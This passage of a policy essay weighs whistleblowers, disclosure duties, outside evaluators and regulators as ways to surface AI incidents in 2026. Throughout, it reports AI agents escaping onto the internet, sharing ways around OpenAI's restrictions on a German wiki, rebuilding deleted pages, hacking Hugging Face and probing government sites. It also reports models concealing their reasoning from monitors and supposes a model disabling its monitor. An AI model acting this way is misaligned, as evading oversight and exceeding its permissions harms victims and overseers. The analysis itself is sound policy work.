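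If nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in until July 20, no whistleblower law could have produced an earlier report of it. A team did see the agents' earlier escape onto the internet about 46 days before the attack began, and an employee could have reported that. But the employee would have had to consider the escape more dangerous than the on-call staff later considered the June alert, and Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the law would have protected the employee. According to House Democrats, two employees did warn about poor monitoring, but they told executives rather than a regulator.

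The incident on the German website DseWiki is a clearer case of a company keeping quiet. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents on the site, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). The agents used it to share answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backup pages. The researchers discovered the activity in late August by searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents.

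Insiders then supplied what the researchers couldn't see. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, a Reuters story, cites two people who said that OpenAI officials had known about the activity for weeks and kept it quiet. Four people said that some inside the company, including legal advisers, resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged one. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI later said it hadn't disclosed the activity because the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported.

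Outside researchers also revealed the RubyGems case. According to Euractiv, OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

Companies' own disclosures were often slow too. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes the October 2025 upload, which OpenAI made public about 11 months later. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers breaches dating back to April, which Anthropic disclosed on July 30. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta came forward only in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The timing suggests that the scandal pushed them to look for incidents, to disclose them, or both. The Associated Press'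 *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the probes of American government sites.

No known whistleblower was the first to reveal any of the seven incidents. The companies were the first to reveal three, outside researchers two, and a victim one. The press was the first to reveal the Medicare site incident, though OpenAI or Australian officials may have told the press about it.

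That zero is weak evidence, because an employee may have written to a regulator in confidence, and California won't publish its first summary of such reports until 2027. More importantly, the table can include only incidents that became public, and all seven left traces on the internet or on somebody else's computers. A model that switches off its monitor inside a laboratory leaves no trace that an outsider could find, so insiders probably matter most in the concealed cases. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four advocacy groups against five AI developers, refers to press reports that companies were investigating thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. If those reports are even roughly right, the seven incidents in the table are a tiny sample of such events.

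That November, more than two dozen insiders described unreleased models to Axios, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. They said that some of the models had concealed how they reached their answers or had given human monitors misleading explanations. Outsiders could not have discovered this alone, but the insiders reported it to a news site rather than a regulator.

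### Insiders instead of disclosure duties

The German website incident also provides a good argument for relying on insiders. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting incidents, but not for this kind of event, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). Legislators have to list reportable incidents before they know what the next model will do, and a company's lawyers can then argue that something new isn't on the list. A law that protects people who warn of a substantial and specific danger doesn't need a list. Such a law also costs the government little and creates no paperwork for companies with nothing to report.

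Insiders can put pressure on a company even if no regulator acts. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that objections from staff, journalists and outside experts have achieved a remarkable amount with modest effort. He thinks this is partly because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and partly because companies fear losing the talented staff they need. Public anger can also come well before a new law. A report can therefore cost the company money even when *r* in the formula is close to zero.

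Insider reporting depends on somebody speaking. If the members of a team of five decide independently, each would need a 13% chance of reporting for an even chance of at least one report, and a 37% chance for a 90% chance of one. Those are high probabilities for people who may lose a career and a large part of their savings, and even they would be too low if fear spread across the team. A country that relied on insiders alone would probably miss most of what small teams know.

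### Duties that give insiders something to report

Because California requires a summary, the researcher with the three failed tests can show officials that the summary doesn't match her results. Officials would still have to decide whether the omission mattered, but she doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous. She is also better protected because she is reporting a possible violation of law.

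The disclosure duty depends just as much on the researcher being able to report. If no one can tell the state that tests are missing, the company risks nothing by leaving them out.

A duty to disclose can therefore raise every term in the formula. Take the team of five again, where the company expected to lose $2.5 million by hiding the results and $10 million by disclosing them. Suppose the duty makes employees a little braver, so that *q* rises from 1% to 2%. It makes reports easier to judge, so that *r* rises from 50% to 80%. And because the company has now misled a regulator, *S* doubles to $200 million. The expected loss from hiding the results is then

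0.8 × (1 − 0.98⁵) × $200 million ≈ $15 million,

and the company discloses. Any two of these changes without the third would have left the figure below $10 million. With other numbers one change might be enough, but the example shows why a weak insider law and a weak disclosure duty can work together when neither works alone.

Stock-market rules may soon have a similar effect at Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026. The company's amended registration statement that month warned that the insurance industry might not be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund. Such a general warning is hard to prove false, but Anthropic's researchers will be able to compare its later filings with their own results. Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protections also now cover them.

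Disclosure duties can give a company a reason not to investigate, however, if the deadline starts when the company discovers an incident. The resistance that OpenAI's investigators reportedly met would be an example, if their account is right. One remedy is to require companies to disclose raw records whether or not they think anything went wrong. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish agent traces, which show what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Publication could expose trade secrets and security flaws, but companies could give the traces to a regulator in confidence.

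Congress could also remove the duties that insiders now rely on. Wiblin thinks Anthropic's draft federal bill would undo most of the main AI safety laws in California, Illinois and New York, although Anthropic has promised to rewrite part of it. An employee in San Francisco could lose the state duty that made her evidence easy to use. How much she gained in return would depend on how broadly the federal bill defined the incidents companies must report.

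### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have some of the strengths of both sources. They have technical skills, can repeat a test, and don't depend on one developer for their careers. METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, published a 91-page analysis of how OpenAI's agents had worked together before and during the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI had asked the evaluators to look only at July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded the team that saw agents reach the internet in May, the alert in June, and the activity on a German website that lasted nearly two months, until July 2. The evaluators could review that week thoroughly and honestly and still tell the public little about what OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier.

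An evaluator invited by a company usually sees what the company agrees to show it. On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman called it "a great idea" to give evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The White House accord that OpenAI signed later that month commits companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, Koch notes, but the accord is voluntary. From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The auditor will check whether the company has complied with the law, which isn't the same as checking whether its models are safe.

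Anthropic's draft bill would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department, review each developer regularly and report any imminent risk on the bill's list within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts. Evaluators could then report these risks without the developer's permission, much as insiders can, and no employee would have to risk their job.

Evaluators would still need employees to tell them where to look, because a visiting team can easily miss a few tests at a company that runs thousands. Whatever OpenAI's reason for dismissing Tomek Korbak, its contact for one group of evaluators, the dismissal may make his former colleagues more careful about what they tell visitors. Congress could reduce that problem by extending whistleblower protections to employees who report to registered evaluators.

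### Who would judge the reports

A report on the three failed tests is useful only if it reaches an agency with the expertise to understand it and the power to act on it, and few agencies have both. California and Illinois send companies' incident reports to emergency-management offices, which exist mainly to deal with disasters. Attorneys general have more power to investigate. Alabama's has sent OpenAI a subpoena, and 15 states had already told the company to preserve its documents, according to The Next Web. But their offices employ mostly lawyers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation can test models, but it isn't a regulator.

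An attorney general who received the three results could ask the Center or an independent evaluator to repeat the tests, which would work well if the company had to provide the same version of the model. If it could refuse, even good scientists would have little evidence beyond the conflicting accounts of the researcher and her employer.

The European AI Office comes closer to having both powers and expertise. It has been able to enforce the AI Act since August 2, 2026, and by September 1 the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, Infobae reports. Even so, outsiders struggled to learn what OpenAI had told it. On September 7 a Commission spokesman said that OpenAI had sent a report about the German website but didn't say when, according to CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. Eleven days later Euractiv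 wrote that OpenAI had not reported that incident, and a spokesman confirmed that the Commission had received no formal report about RubyGems. OpenAI may have reported the website incident only after the press exposed it, which would explain both accounts. Without the date, outsiders can't tell whether the duty to report gave the Commission any information that it couldn't have read in the news.

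An agency that believes a report also needs some way to stop the danger. Under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department could block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of harm above about the same threshold as California's. Wiblin says the judge's order would expire after 45 days, and the department would then have to prove its whole case again.
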